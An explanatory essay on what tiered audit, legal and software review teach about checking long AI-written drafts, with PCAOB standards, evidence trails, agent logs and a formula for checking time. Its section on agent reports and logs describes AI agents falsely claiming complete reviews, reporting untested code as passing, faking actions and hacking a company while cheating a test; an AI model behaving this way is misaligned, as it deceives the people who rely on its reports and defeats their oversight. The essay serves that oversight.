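# What tiered review of junior work in firms teaches about checking long AI-written work

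## How firms check delegated work

In tiered review, one person prepares a piece of work and successively more senior people check it before anyone outside relies on it. Audit firms have used it for generations, and law firms, consulting firms and software companies have their own versions. Firms do this mostly for economic reasons. Junior staff are cheaper and more numerous than senior staff, and a client wants something close to senior judgment without paying senior rates for every hour. So a junior does most of the work, and someone more senior spends fewer hours checking it.

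The drafter is whoever prepares the work (audit researchers write "preparer"), and the reviewer is whoever checks it. The work product is what the client finally gets, such as a report, a court brief, an audit opinion or a body of code. An escaped error is one that is still there at delivery. Review is meant to keep escaped errors few and to train the drafter. *Coaching Today's Auditors*, a study of how audit supervisors treat the people whose work they review, gives the two aims equal weight.

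Auditing is the natural place to begin because a regulator has written down the reviewer's duties and researchers have run experiments on audit reviewers for decades. An audit is an independent examination of a company's financial statements. It ends in an opinion, usually a few pages long, on whether the statements present the company's finances fairly. The auditors support that opinion with a much larger file of working papers, which record what they did, what evidence they found and how their conclusions follow from it. Reviewers spend most of their effort checking the work in that file, and much less on the wording of the opinion.

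Experienced auditors spend much of their time checking other people's work. Bamber and Ramsay, writing in the *Journal of Accountancy*, put review at more than half of an audit manager's time. *Coaching Today's Auditors* gives a lower figure, up to 30% of supervisors' time, with about a fifth of that going to coaching. Rank may explain some of the difference, since the higher figure covers only managers.

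### One audit file on its way up

One working paper in the audit of a large company covers the search for unrecorded liabilities. A company can look healthier than it is by leaving December's bills out of December's books, and many companies do this by accident. To find such bills, a staff auditor, often only a year or two out of university, lists the payments the company made in the weeks after year-end, pulls the invoices behind them and works out which year each one belongs to. The auditor then writes up which payments they tested, what they found in the invoices, and whether the company's recorded liabilities look complete.

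The paper goes first to the senior, who runs the daily work at the client's offices. Much of the senior's reviewing is informal and continuous, such as answering questions and watching the drafter work, but the finished paper still gets its own review. The senior compares it with the evidence in the file and writes review notes, which are queries and instructions that the drafter must resolve before the senior will sign. A senior who has doubts may also redo part of the drafter's work from the sources, for example by rechecking a few of the same invoices. Reviewers use this method, called reperformance, sparingly because a review that repeated every test would cost as much as the audit.

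The manager, who typically has several audits going at once, reviews the liabilities paper next and reads it alongside the rest of the file. A result that looked fine alone may conflict with what the team found in purchasing or inventory. How managers review depends a good deal on the people involved. Gibbins and Trotman (2002), in *Audit Review*, combined a model of the manager's review with a questionnaire about actual reviews. In their model, the review depends on what the manager expects of the client, the drafter and the partner, and on the manager's own approach and circumstances. A manager who has worked with a careful staff auditor for two years starts reading with some idea of where that person tends to make mistakes.

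Above the manager is the engagement partner, who has primary responsibility for the audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, regulates the firms that audit listed companies in the United States, and under PCAOB's *AS 1201*, its standard on supervision, the partner may hand supervisory work to seniors and managers but keeps the responsibility. Their help "does not replace or reduce" it. Nor does the partner have to read everything. The partner must review enough of the documentation to determine four things:

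- that the team performed the audit as planned;
- that the significant judgments were appropriate, and that the team dealt properly with significant findings and with whatever its members had raised (each of them has a duty to speak up);
- that sufficient evidence supports the conclusions in the audit report;
- that the team has identified the matters it must communicate under professional and legal rules, and has communicated them properly.

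All of this has to happen before the firm releases its report. In an ordinary year the partner may never open the liabilities paper, but if the search turned up a large unrecorded bill, the partner will read about it.

The last reviewer of an audit comes from outside the audit team. The PCAOB's *AS 1220* requires an engagement quality review of every audit done under the board's standards, and the client may not use the audit report until the quality reviewer approves its release. The reviewer must know enough to have led the audit, and may be another partner in the firm or someone from outside it. Except at some small firms, the reviewer may not have led either of the company's two previous audits. The reviewer also may not make decisions for the team, because they would then be reviewing their own choices.

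The quality reviewer evaluates the team's significant judgments. These include how large an error would matter to an investor (materiality), which risks needed special attention and what the team did about them, and how the team dealt with the misstatements it found. The reviewer talks to the partner and the team, reads the papers that bear on those judgments, and must also consider significant risks that the team failed to identify. The reviewer is not expected to go through the whole file, and may give approval only if "not aware of a significant engagement deficiency", such as too little evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. Approval is therefore weaker than a finding that the file is free of error, because it rests on what one qualified person knew after a limited review. Amendments to four paragraphs of the standard take effect on 15 December 2026, but they do not change the paragraphs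 that set out this core duty and the terms of approval.

### The three questions

The senior, the manager and the partner review the file at different levels of detail, but under AS 1201 they ask the same three questions about any piece of work in it.

1. Did the team perform the work and document it? For the liabilities paper, this means that the staff auditor really pulled the invoices and recorded which ones.
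2. Did the procedures achieve their objectives? The purpose of the search is to find missing bills. Suppose the staff auditor tested payments from the first two weeks of January, and the company pays its suppliers after sixty days. Every invoice in the test may check out perfectly, and the test would still have had almost no chance of finding a December bill.
3. Do the results support the conclusions? If five of the thirty invoices in the test belonged to the old year and were missing from its books, then "recorded liabilities are complete" does not follow, however neatly the paper lays out the thirty.

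A paper can pass any one of these checks and fail another, and each requires something different from the reviewer. The first requires access to the evidence and some patience. The second requires knowledge that may not be in the paper, in this case how quickly the company pays its bills, and a reviewer who lacks it will probably see nothing wrong. The third requires comparing the conclusion with the results, which is harder than reading the conclusion and then skimming the results for reassurance.

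How closely a supervisor must check the work depends on the risk and on the skill of the person who did it, but the three questions stay the same.

Reviewers record their doubts in review notes, where they may simply ask for a correction or put probing questions to the drafter. In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, 132 practising audit seniors reviewed a paper documenting a search for unrecorded liabilities, in which the researchers had planted errors. Seniors whose notes did more to develop the drafter also found more of the planted errors, but they took longer over the review. This is a correlation, and careful reviewers may simply do both. Probing questions are useful only if the drafter did the work, remembers it and can answer.

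### Law firms and software teams

In a law firm, an associate researches the question and drafts the brief. A more senior lawyer reads it, looks up the cases the argument depends on, and checks that they exist, that later courts have not overturned them, and that they support the point. A partner decides the strategy, and a lawyer signs the filing and is responsible to the court for it. These tiers come more from custom than from regulation, and they vary with the firm and the size of the matter. The reviewer usually has no equivalent of the audit file, only the draft, its citations and perhaps a research memo.

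Software teams check work through code review. A programmer proposes a change, a tool displays the new lines beside the old ones, and automated tests run. At least one colleague reads the change, comments on it and approves it before it joins the product. The reviewer is often a peer rather than a superior, so the tiers are flatter than in an audit firm. Reviewers also have an easier job than auditors because running the code settles some questions that would otherwise need a reader's judgment, and because the team can often reverse a bad change the same afternoon. A law firm, by contrast, cannot easily take back a brief that a judge has read.

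### Mechanical errors, conceptual errors and omissions

Audit researchers sort the faults in a working paper by kind, and the distinction carries over to other written work.

A mechanical error is a mistake in carrying out a task. For example, a staff auditor types $84,000 where the invoice has $48,000, or ticks a box confirming that an invoice matches a payment without looking at the invoice. Anyone who can read the source document can find the error by comparing it with the auditor's work.

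A conceptual error is an error of judgment, such as using the wrong test, making a wrong assumption, or drawing a conclusion that the evidence does not support. The January test of a company that pays after sixty days is an example. Every figure in the paper is right, but the paper is still no good because it uses the wrong sources. Comparing it with those sources line by line would not reveal the error.

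An omission is something that should be in the work product but is not. Suppose the company received a large shipment on 29 December and the supplier has not yet sent a bill. The staff auditor will find no payment or invoice for it, so a careful search would also cover the warehouse's delivery records. If the working paper never mentions deliveries, the reviewer has no statement to question and must already have an idea of what a complete paper would contain.

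According to Bamber and Ramsay, the professional literature has advised firms to have seniors review for mechanical errors and managers for conceptual ones, though in practice both ranks have often reviewed for both.

### Why the question arises now

For most of the history of tiered review, slow drafting limited how quickly work reached reviewers. If a junior needed three weeks to write a long report, the senior had three weeks to see parts of it, ask questions and plan the review, and could read the result in much less time than it had taken to write.

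AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, remove the brake. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks their progress with the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in the hours a human expert would need, at which an agent should succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked at public models for METR in November 2026 and reported that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

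By this definition, an agent fails as often as it succeeds on tasks at the horizon. METR can check the answers to its tasks, so it knows which attempts failed. In an office, nobody has the answer beforehand, so the reviewer has to find out whether the attempt succeeded.

There is also a dispute about how well such measurements describe ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimate of the same kind for the best models of 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours of a skilled person's time, more than three working days, while OpenAI's central figure works out at about twelve minutes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2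 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. The dispute matters less to reviewers than it may seem. If Naam is right, agents are less dependable on messy work than the benchmark suggests, so their drafts need more checking but still arrive in minutes.

AI-written documents also tend to be long. Terrible Software's *You Got Faster. Your Company Didn’t* (2026), an essay on an engineering blog, describes an engineer who used to spend an afternoon writing a short technical brief and now gets one several times as long from a model in a few minutes. The brief includes the claim that a migration will touch nine database tables. When a colleague wrote such a sentence by hand, reviewers could assume that somebody had counted. Now they cannot tell which statements the engineer has checked, so each reviewer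 has to treat every line as unverified, and together they spend the hours that the engineer saved. The essay is an anecdote without measurements, but there are signs of the same pressure on a larger scale. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, argues that teams now produce code faster than developers can read it. He cites as support a paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who analysed 445 million work events from about 720,000 engineers at 655 firms.

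Suppose a consulting firm asks an AI agent whether a client should enter a new market, and within an hour the agent produces a fluent 60-page report. The report makes 300 claims, an average of five per page. A claim here is a statement that somebody could check against a source and find true or false, such as a market size, a competitor's price, or the date a rule takes effect. Three of the 300 claims are false.

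This 60-page draft is good by most standards, with 99% of its 300 claims correct. A partner could read it in two hours at two minutes a page. Checking every claim against its source, at five minutes each, would take 25 hours, or about three working days, for a draft the agent wrote in less than one hour. Reading alone is a weak substitute because a false market size looks exactly like a true one. The three false claims sit on at most three pages, so at least 57 pages contain none, and a reviewer who spot-checks those pages will think better of the drafter. The errors may also differ in importance, since one may be a founding date that nobody will use and another the import tariff on which the whole recommendation rests. The 99% figure also excludes omissions, such as a failure to mention that the client would need a licence.

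A partner checking the report also wouldn't know that it contains three false claims. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, as saying that people who check AI output don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be, or what kind it is, so they have no clear sign of when to stop. After finding two false claims, the partner cannot tell how many remain, if any.

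## Asking for a draft that can be checked

The partner with the 60-page market-entry draft cannot know how many of its 300 claims are false, but can require the drafter to hand over the evidence for them. The partner then doesn't have to find a source for each claim before checking it, so each check takes less time and the partner misses fewer errors in the same hours of review. Audit firms have long demanded such evidence from juniors, and the US audit regulator has set a written standard for how much is enough.

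### The trail in an audit file

When a staff auditor searches for unrecorded liabilities, the conclusion may take one sentence. Most of the working paper is there so that someone else can check that sentence. The paper lists payments and invoices, with cross-references from the totals to the invoices and from the paper to the rest of the file. Initials and dates show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

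*AS 1215*, the PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, requires a record from which an experienced auditor with "no previous connection with the engagement" can understand the procedures, evidence, results and conclusions, and can tell who did the work, who reviewed it and on what dates. "Experienced" means having a reasonable understanding of auditing and having studied the company's industry. This requirement predates the amendments to the standard that take effect on 15 December 2026.

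The PCAOB adapted the test from the US General Accounting Office, whose auditors had long reviewed government audits they had taken no part in. Such a reviewer can rely only on the file. The board also reasoned that oral explanations take time and are sometimes inaccurate, and that the people who know what happened may have left before the next audit.

Some of the detailed rules make it harder for a file that merely looks complete to pass the test. An auditor who inspects documents must identify them or state how they were chosen (for example, every 40th sales invoice starting with number 452), so that a reviewer can pull the same ones. On significant matters, the file must include any information that contradicts the final conclusion. An initialed checklist is generally not enough by itself to prove that anyone carried out the steps. If a doubt arises after the file has closed, the team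 cannot settle it with an oral explanation alone. The board had proposed a stricter rule presuming that undocumented work had not been done, but dropped the wording after commenters objected to its possible effect in court.

Commenters also warned that a duty to write everything down would add paperwork without improving audits. The board answered that auditors did not need to record every conversation or interim conclusion. The warning applies even more to an AI drafter, which can generate a supporting file of any length.

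### The same trail for an AI draft

An AI drafter can supply most of this cheaply. For the market-entry draft, the partner might ask for:

- a claim-to-source table, which links each claim to the exact passage that supports it, with a page number and a date;
- every calculation as a spreadsheet or script that the partner can rerun with other inputs;
- a list of what the drafter searched for and did not find, with the search terms and the places searched;
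- a list of assumptions, and of any sources that contradict a conclusion;
- in place of initials, a note of which model wrote the draft, when, on what instructions, and which parts a person has since edited or checked.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests a prompt for the first item in *How people check Claude's work* (2026). The user tells the AI to quote the exact passage behind each factual claim and to label as "unsourced" any claim that comes from its general knowledge. The reviewer can then start with the unsourced claims.

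For code, the equivalent is a list of every changed line and tests that the reviewer can run. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests aren't independent evidence. If the AI misunderstood the request, both may contain the same misunderstanding, so the reviewer has to check whether the tests match the request.

Some tools already produce a trail of this kind. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes software in which an AI evaluates a document against set criteria and, for each one, gives a justification, excerpts from the document and the relevant policy clause. Reviewers can check whether the excerpts support the justification without redoing the whole evaluation, but they must complete their own assessment before they see the AI's. The developers demonstrated the tool on one simulated peer review and did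 not measure whether it helped reviewers catch more errors.

How much time a claim-to-source table saves depends on the claim. Suppose the client in the market-entry example makes electric bicycles. Five of the 300 claims might look like this, with rough times for a reviewer who has the table open:

| Claim | What the drafter attaches | What the reviewer does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure: buyers spent €410 million on electric bicycles in 2025 | The row from the statistics office's table, with heading, unit and year | Compares the number, unit, year and product category | 1 minute |
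| Quotation: the transport minister promised subsidies "until at least 2030" | The passage from the transcript and the sentences around it | Matches the words and reads the sentences around them | 1 minute |
| Legal proposition: importers need no licence for motors under 250 watts | The section of the statute, its date, definitions, exceptions and known amendments | Reads the rule, then works out whether it is still in force and covers this product | 30 minutes or more, perhaps with a lawyer |
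| Inference: the market can support a third large supplier by 2028 | The claims it rests on, the calculation and the assumptions | Reruns the calculation with slower growth and judges whether the conclusion follows | 30 minutes or more |
| Non-existence: no competitor repairs bicycles at customers' homes | The competitors examined, search terms, languages and dates | Repeats a few searches and tries one that the drafter did not | 15 minutes, without certainty |

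The figure and the quotation are quick to check because the reviewer only has to compare two short texts. The wording of the statute is just as quick to compare, but the passage can't show whether a later law has changed it. No source states the inference, so it has no supporting passage. Finding one competitor that offers home repairs would refute the claim that none does, but a search that finds none only makes the reviewer more confident in the claim.

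Checking all 300 claims at five minutes each would have taken 25 hours. If 200 of them are figures and quotations that now take one minute each, and the other 100 still take five, the total drops to just under 12 hours. That is probably optimistic, because the licence question takes far longer than five minutes to check.

### More checking or more trust

Supplied evidence helps only if reviewers look at it, and people often don't. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without telling them to use the references. Hover and click rates for the references stayed below 25% for every system, yet satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even where the references were poor. The study was small, and mouse movements are an imperfect measure of attention.

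People give a more flattering picture of their own checking when asked about it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what an AI tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. One said they check only answers that seem wrong or unclear, which lets plausible errors through.

Evidence can raise trust even when nobody opens it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which sources made people more confident in AI answers, although they often didn't open the links. Participants used evidence more when it appeared beside the answer. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), users trusted a tool more because it had features for checking its output. One participant said a compare function increased their trust even when no double-check result was available.

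The best test of what to put beside a claim to help readers check it is a randomised experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). They asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three science news articles, with about 30% of the answers wrong by design. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a second AI's explanation of whether the answer was right.

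Overall accuracy was 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the explanation, and the groups did not differ significantly. The average judgment took 46 seconds with the article, 33 with the paragraphs and 25 with the explanation. But people who had the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were right. As a rough estimate from the acceptance and accuracy figures, people caught about four in five wrong answers with the paragraphs, three in four with the full article and two in five with the explanation. The explanation group still scored well overall because it accepted most of the answers, and most of them were right.

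By the same arithmetic, people who had the paragraphs also rejected about one correct answer in six. In a draft with 297 true claims, that rate would produce nearly 50 false alarms, though reviewers might well be less suspicious where errors are rarer. When answers summarised or combined several facts, people judged them significantly more accurately with the full article than with the explanation, and the article may also have helped more than the paragraphs. Although the participants were members of the public with no stake in the answers, the result favours asking the drafter for quoted passages and a link to the full source over asking it to explain why each claim is right.

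Professional reviewers may be harder to reassure. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners matched questions about code changes written by people and by AI. About 65% reported lower initial trust in the AI's changes. When asked what most often convinces them that they have verified a change enough to approve it, 41% chose tests for human-written code, but 24% did for AI-written code. The share who chose reasoning through the critical cases themselves was 29% for human-written code and 55% for AI-written code.

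More reviewers ran or inspected tests for AI changes (65%) than for human ones (52%), but fewer considered the results enough to approve the change. Some complained that AI-written tests and explanations were shallow or overconfident. Rahman and colleagues call this a problem of "evidence ownership", meaning that reviewers want a person who can answer for the evidence. About a third wanted an explicit statement of ownership with an AI change, twice the share who wanted one with a human change.

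These are stated judgments, and the researchers did not watch anyone review code. They also cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. Reviewers who say they hold AI work to a higher standard may not do so when they review a particular change.

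### A real source that does not support the claim

Suppose the partner opens the table cited for the €410 million figure. The link works, the statistics office is real, and the quoted row contains the number. But the heading three lines above it is "bicycles, parts and accessories", so the figure covers much more than electric bicycles. A reviewer who only compares numbers will approve the claim. An invented source, like those that have got lawyers into trouble in court, is easier to catch because a reviewer who looks for it won't find it.

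The drafter can reduce this risk by quoting the heading, units and footnotes along with the cell. The partner can reduce it further by reading the passage and deciding what it supports before reading the claim.

Even academic peer review has no firm routine for checking citations. The reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) had received little guidance on how to do it, and several had started to worry about citations only as AI-generated references became common. Some researchers and reviewers favour checking the most important citations first.

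It is hard to tell how often AI drafters cite real sources wrongly. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, agents misrepresented their references in 0.8% of cases and their own actions in 10.3%. The low figure for references is not very reassuring, because a user soon notices that a file has not changed but has to open and read the source to learn that a citation is wrong.

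### The drafter's account and the log

An AI agent usually finishes by summarizing which files it read, which tests it ran and which problems it found. Like a junior's initialed checklist, this summary can list work that wasn't done. One user in *Babysitting AI Agents* discovered that an agent had reported an update as done but left one of the 15 files unchanged.

Agents, however, leave a record that juniors do not. The software that runs an agent can log each search, command and opened file, and the agent does not write that log. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used such logs to check agents' reports. They gave twelve models five jobs, such as a security audit and a review of mathematical proofs, each of which required reading a set of files with planted errors. Each set was small enough for the model to read in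 full. The researchers counted a file as read if the model had received even one line unique to it.

By that lenient measure, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the report misled the user. In just over half of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly and falsely claimed a complete review, and the rest of the misleading reports did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted errors, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed the jobs to be demanding, so the rates may be lower on ordinary work.

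The problem also occurs in ordinary work, in a milder form. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares final reports with logs from thousands of real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the report mentioned about one action in eleven. Nobody wants a summary that lists all 59 actions, so the omissions matter less than the unsupported claims. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. In another, the agent reported a new code submission that it had not created.

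For the market-entry draft, a simple script can first check whether each source in the claim-to-source table appears in the log. If the draft cites 90 documents and the agent opened only 70 of them, the other 20 came from search previews or the model's memory, and the partner should check those first. The partner can then look in the log for the action behind each claim about an outcome. If the draft says "We confirmed the tariff with the customs database," the log should show a query to that database.

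Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had another AI make the comparison, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The AI marked 67% of the claims as supported by the log, while the hand check found support for 36%. The sample was not representative, so neither number is an error rate for agents in general, but the AI clearly accepted too many claims. Their paper also cites user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who found raw logs cumbersome and built an interface to help people find errors. The interface improved people's confidence more than their accuracy.

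A complete log still shows only that the material reached the model. In a study by Smyth and colleagues, the agent reported 83% of planted errors when it had read all the relevant evidence, but under 2% when some or all of it was unread. A source missing from the log is therefore strong grounds for doubt, but reviewers still need to check logged sources as usual.

The log must also be kept where the agent can't tamper with it. Smyth and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. METR found clear signs of faked actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, proposes a rule that would suit an audit firm: an agent's own report is enough to mark work as ready for inspection, but only independently observed evidence is enough to mark it as complete.

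### One review at the end, or several along the way

Audit seniors review much of the work while it is being done. A partner can do the same with an AI by splitting the market-entry job into stages and approving each before the next begins: first the question and market definition, then the sources and data, then the calculations and assumptions, and then the conclusions and text. If the drafter has counted ordinary bicycles in the market, the partner can fix the definition in one line at the first stage. If the mistake isn't found until the end, it may have affected forty claims, even though each claim matches its source.

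When a junior writes the report, catching that mistake early saves weeks of their work. An AI can redraft the whole report in minutes, so catching it early mainly saves the reviewer's time. A partner who finds the wrong definition after ten hours of checking figures has to check many of them again.

Wang and colleagues argue that coding agents need decision points of this kind because they too often leave the user to accept or reject a finished job. Some of the 129 Claude users whom Anthropic interviewed had added an approval step after each stage once they had missed an error. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Anthropic measured whether working in stages reduces the number of missed errors. About a third of the practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues counted smaller, staged changes among the most useful aids for AI work, and 40% did so for human work. However, when deciding how far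 to trust a change, they gave more weight to its size if it came from an AI than if it came from a person.

When work is reviewed in stages, the agent may finish each stage in minutes and then wait hours for the partner, who has to pick up the job again each time. Approving a plan is also a weak check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps, and that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it had done. The partner should therefore approve something the agent has produced, such as the table of sources, rather than its description of what it will do next.

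An agent may also change approved material while working on a later stage. A list of changes between versions lets the partner see this without rereading everything. The partner still has to read the whole report at the end to catch contradictions between sections. For example, the data section may use a 6% tariff and the conclusion a 2% one, and a reviewer who reads them a week apart can easily approve both.

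## Deciding how much to check

A reviewer with a good trail of evidence still has to decide how much of it to check. Audit firms review some work more closely than other work. Under the PCAOB's AS 1201, supervisors must consider the size and complexity of the company, the work assigned to each person, the risk of a material misstatement, and the person's knowledge, skill and ability. A senior might go through a first-year's search for unrecorded liabilities invoice by invoice if the client's purchasing records are disorganized, but spend only ten minutes on an experienced colleague's workpaper on prepaid rent.

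The standard treats specialists in much the same way. When a valuation expert employed by the firm helps with the audit, the depth of supervision depends on the risk, the expert's ability, and how much the auditor's conclusion relies on the expert's work. When another audit firm does part of the work, the lead auditor normally reviews that firm's plan, but may have to choose the tests itself if the work needs closer supervision. So closer supervision can also mean giving the drafter less freedom at the start.

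AS 1201 lists the factors to consider but leaves weighing them to the reviewer's judgment. It has no rule for whether a careless junior on a safe account needs more attention than a careful one on a risky account, or for when to stop checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a way to work out both from a few numbers.

### When checking pays

Lijo treats checking as a search for something that may not be there, using mathematics that B. O. Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. The calculation needs four quantities:

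- *q*, the probability that the draft contains an error that matters;
- *k*, the average number of minutes it takes to find such an error if there is one;
- *R*, the minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer has found;
- *c*, the minutes an escaped error costs later, whoever has to spend them.

If a reviewer searches steadily for *V* minutes with no idea where the error might be, the chance of finding an error that is there is 1 − e^(−V/k). This chance is 63% after *k* minutes and 86% after 2*k* minutes, so each extra minute adds less than the one before.

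Finding an error saves *c* − *R* minutes, because the reviewer pays for a repair now and avoids the larger cost later. At the start of the search, each minute has a chance of about *q*/*k* of turning up an error, so it saves *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes on average. It also costs one minute. Checking therefore pays only if

q > k / (c − R).

Below that threshold, the reviewer should pass the draft without checking it. Above it, the reviewer should continue until another minute saves no more than it costs, which happens at

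V = k × ln(q / threshold).

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that escapes wastes 600 minutes, or ten hours. The threshold error rate is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the rate is 11.8 times the threshold, and the best checking time is 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes.

The same formula gives these results for better and worse drafters:

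| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Chance of finding an error that is there | Drafts with an error after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% |

### Better drafters and easier checks

The last column of the table shows that the client receives as many errors from a drafter who makes errors in 1% of drafts as from one who makes them in 30%.

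This happens because the reviewer checks until the chance that an error remains in the draft falls to 0.85%, the point at which more checking is no longer worthwhile. A worse draft takes longer to reach that point. If a firm replaces a model that errs in 10% of drafts with one that errs in 1%, it saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but its clients see no improvement. Every tenfold reduction in the error rate saves the same 11.5 minutes, as long as the rate stays above 0.85%. A better drafter reduces the number of errors that escape only when its error rate is below 0.85%, because the reviewer no longer checks those drafts.

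Easier checking reduces the number of errors that get through. Suppose better evidence halves the time it takes to find an error, from 5 minutes to 2.5. The threshold falls to 0.42%, and so does the share of drafts that go out with an error. The best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 for the drafter with a 10% error rate. For the drafter with a 1% error rate, it rises from under a minute to about two, because some checks that weren't worth doing become worthwhile.

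This is a reason to spend effort on the claim-to-source table as well as on a better model. Some evidence suggests that tools can make checking quicker. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 jobs done by web agents. The agents took about twelve steps and visited five pages per job, but only about three of the steps and two of the pages mattered for checking the answer. Their tool picks out those pages and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place, so a user can see, for example, that the agent looked for apartments in the wrong city. In a trial with 14 people, the tool significantly reduced the time they took on tasks they completed correctly. It also missed about 14% of the pages that mattered, which is a problem for anyone who looks only at what it selects.

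That trial supports the claim about time better than the claim about errors. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, short excerpts also saved people time but did not make them significantly more accurate. Lijo lists the prediction that easier checking reduces escaped errors as untested. The formula implies this only if reviewers respond by checking down to the new threshold, and real reviewers may finish earlier instead.

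### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters. A 60-page report with 300 claims will usually contain several, so it makes more sense to apply the reasoning to each claim separately. Suppose 1% of the claims are false, and a five-minute lookup shows for certain whether a claim is true. The lookup is worthwhile if dealing with an error later would take at least 500 minutes (a little over eight hours) longer than dealing with it now. In the market-entry report, a wrong import tariff would easily exceed that threshold, but a wrong founding date would not. If the drafter has supplied the supporting passage and the lookup takes one minute, the threshold drops to 100 minutes, and many more claims are worth checking.

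Lijo's formula also assumes that every minute of searching is equally likely to reveal an error that is still there. But in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi describe early checking as picking up the obvious errors and deeper checking as requiring more effort, such as recalculating a result or consulting an expert. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the logarithmic rule failed, and the share of escaped errors no longer stayed constant as the drafter improved.

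How the reviewer spends the time also matters. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people judged whether an AI agent had completed a task correctly. Of those who inspected only the finished output, 1 of 10 judged correctly, compared with 17 of 23 who also checked it against other material, such as the original instructions or a rerun of one step. The numbers are small, and the people who made comparisons may have been more careful anyway. But one error was hard to see in the output, and nobody found it without seeing the agent's steps, so an hour of rereading the output would not have helped much. A similar formula in *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) allows for this by including a share of errors that no amount of review removes.

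Some of the other assumptions matter less. Lijo assumes that the reviewer reads the whole draft even after finding an error. If the reviewer stops at the first error, the share of drafts with an escaped error varies slightly, from 0.84% when 2% of drafts contain an error to 0.60% when 30% do. Slightly more errors then get through in better drafters' work, because the reviewer checks it less hard. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which take time but don't let errors through, and bad repairs, which can take time and let errors through.

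The hardest number to supply is probably *c*. Lijo doesn't measure it, and the loss often falls on someone other than the reviewer. A partner who counts only the hours their own team would spend on a correction, and not the client's losses from entering the wrong market, will set *c* too low and check too little, even though their checking time is optimal under the formula.

### When reviewers are busy

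Lijo counts a minute of the reviewer's time as one minute, but when thirty drafts are waiting, that minute also delays each of them by a minute. Bartolucci and Vivo give this delay a weight and derive the same kind of threshold. As the queue grows, the weight increases and raises the threshold, so the team passes more drafts unchecked and spends less time on the rest.

In one of their numerical examples, risky drafts become more common. These drafts take longer to check, which adds to the congestion, and the threshold for review rises from about 11% to about 33%. The team now passes a draft without review even if it has a 30% chance of containing an error. Each decision is correct given the queue, but the reviewers end up skipping more drafts when drafts are riskier.

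AI drafting can also lengthen the queue even when it reduces the average time per task. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes one hour by hand. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of the drafts come back later for long repairs, which brings the average to 51 minutes per task. These repairs hold up the tasks behind them, so tasks wait longer with AI than without it unless the manual team would have been busy more than about 76% of the time.

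Software companies have the best records of what reviewers do when they have many more drafts to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, output per developer had nearly doubled, and so had the number of changes per reviewer. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

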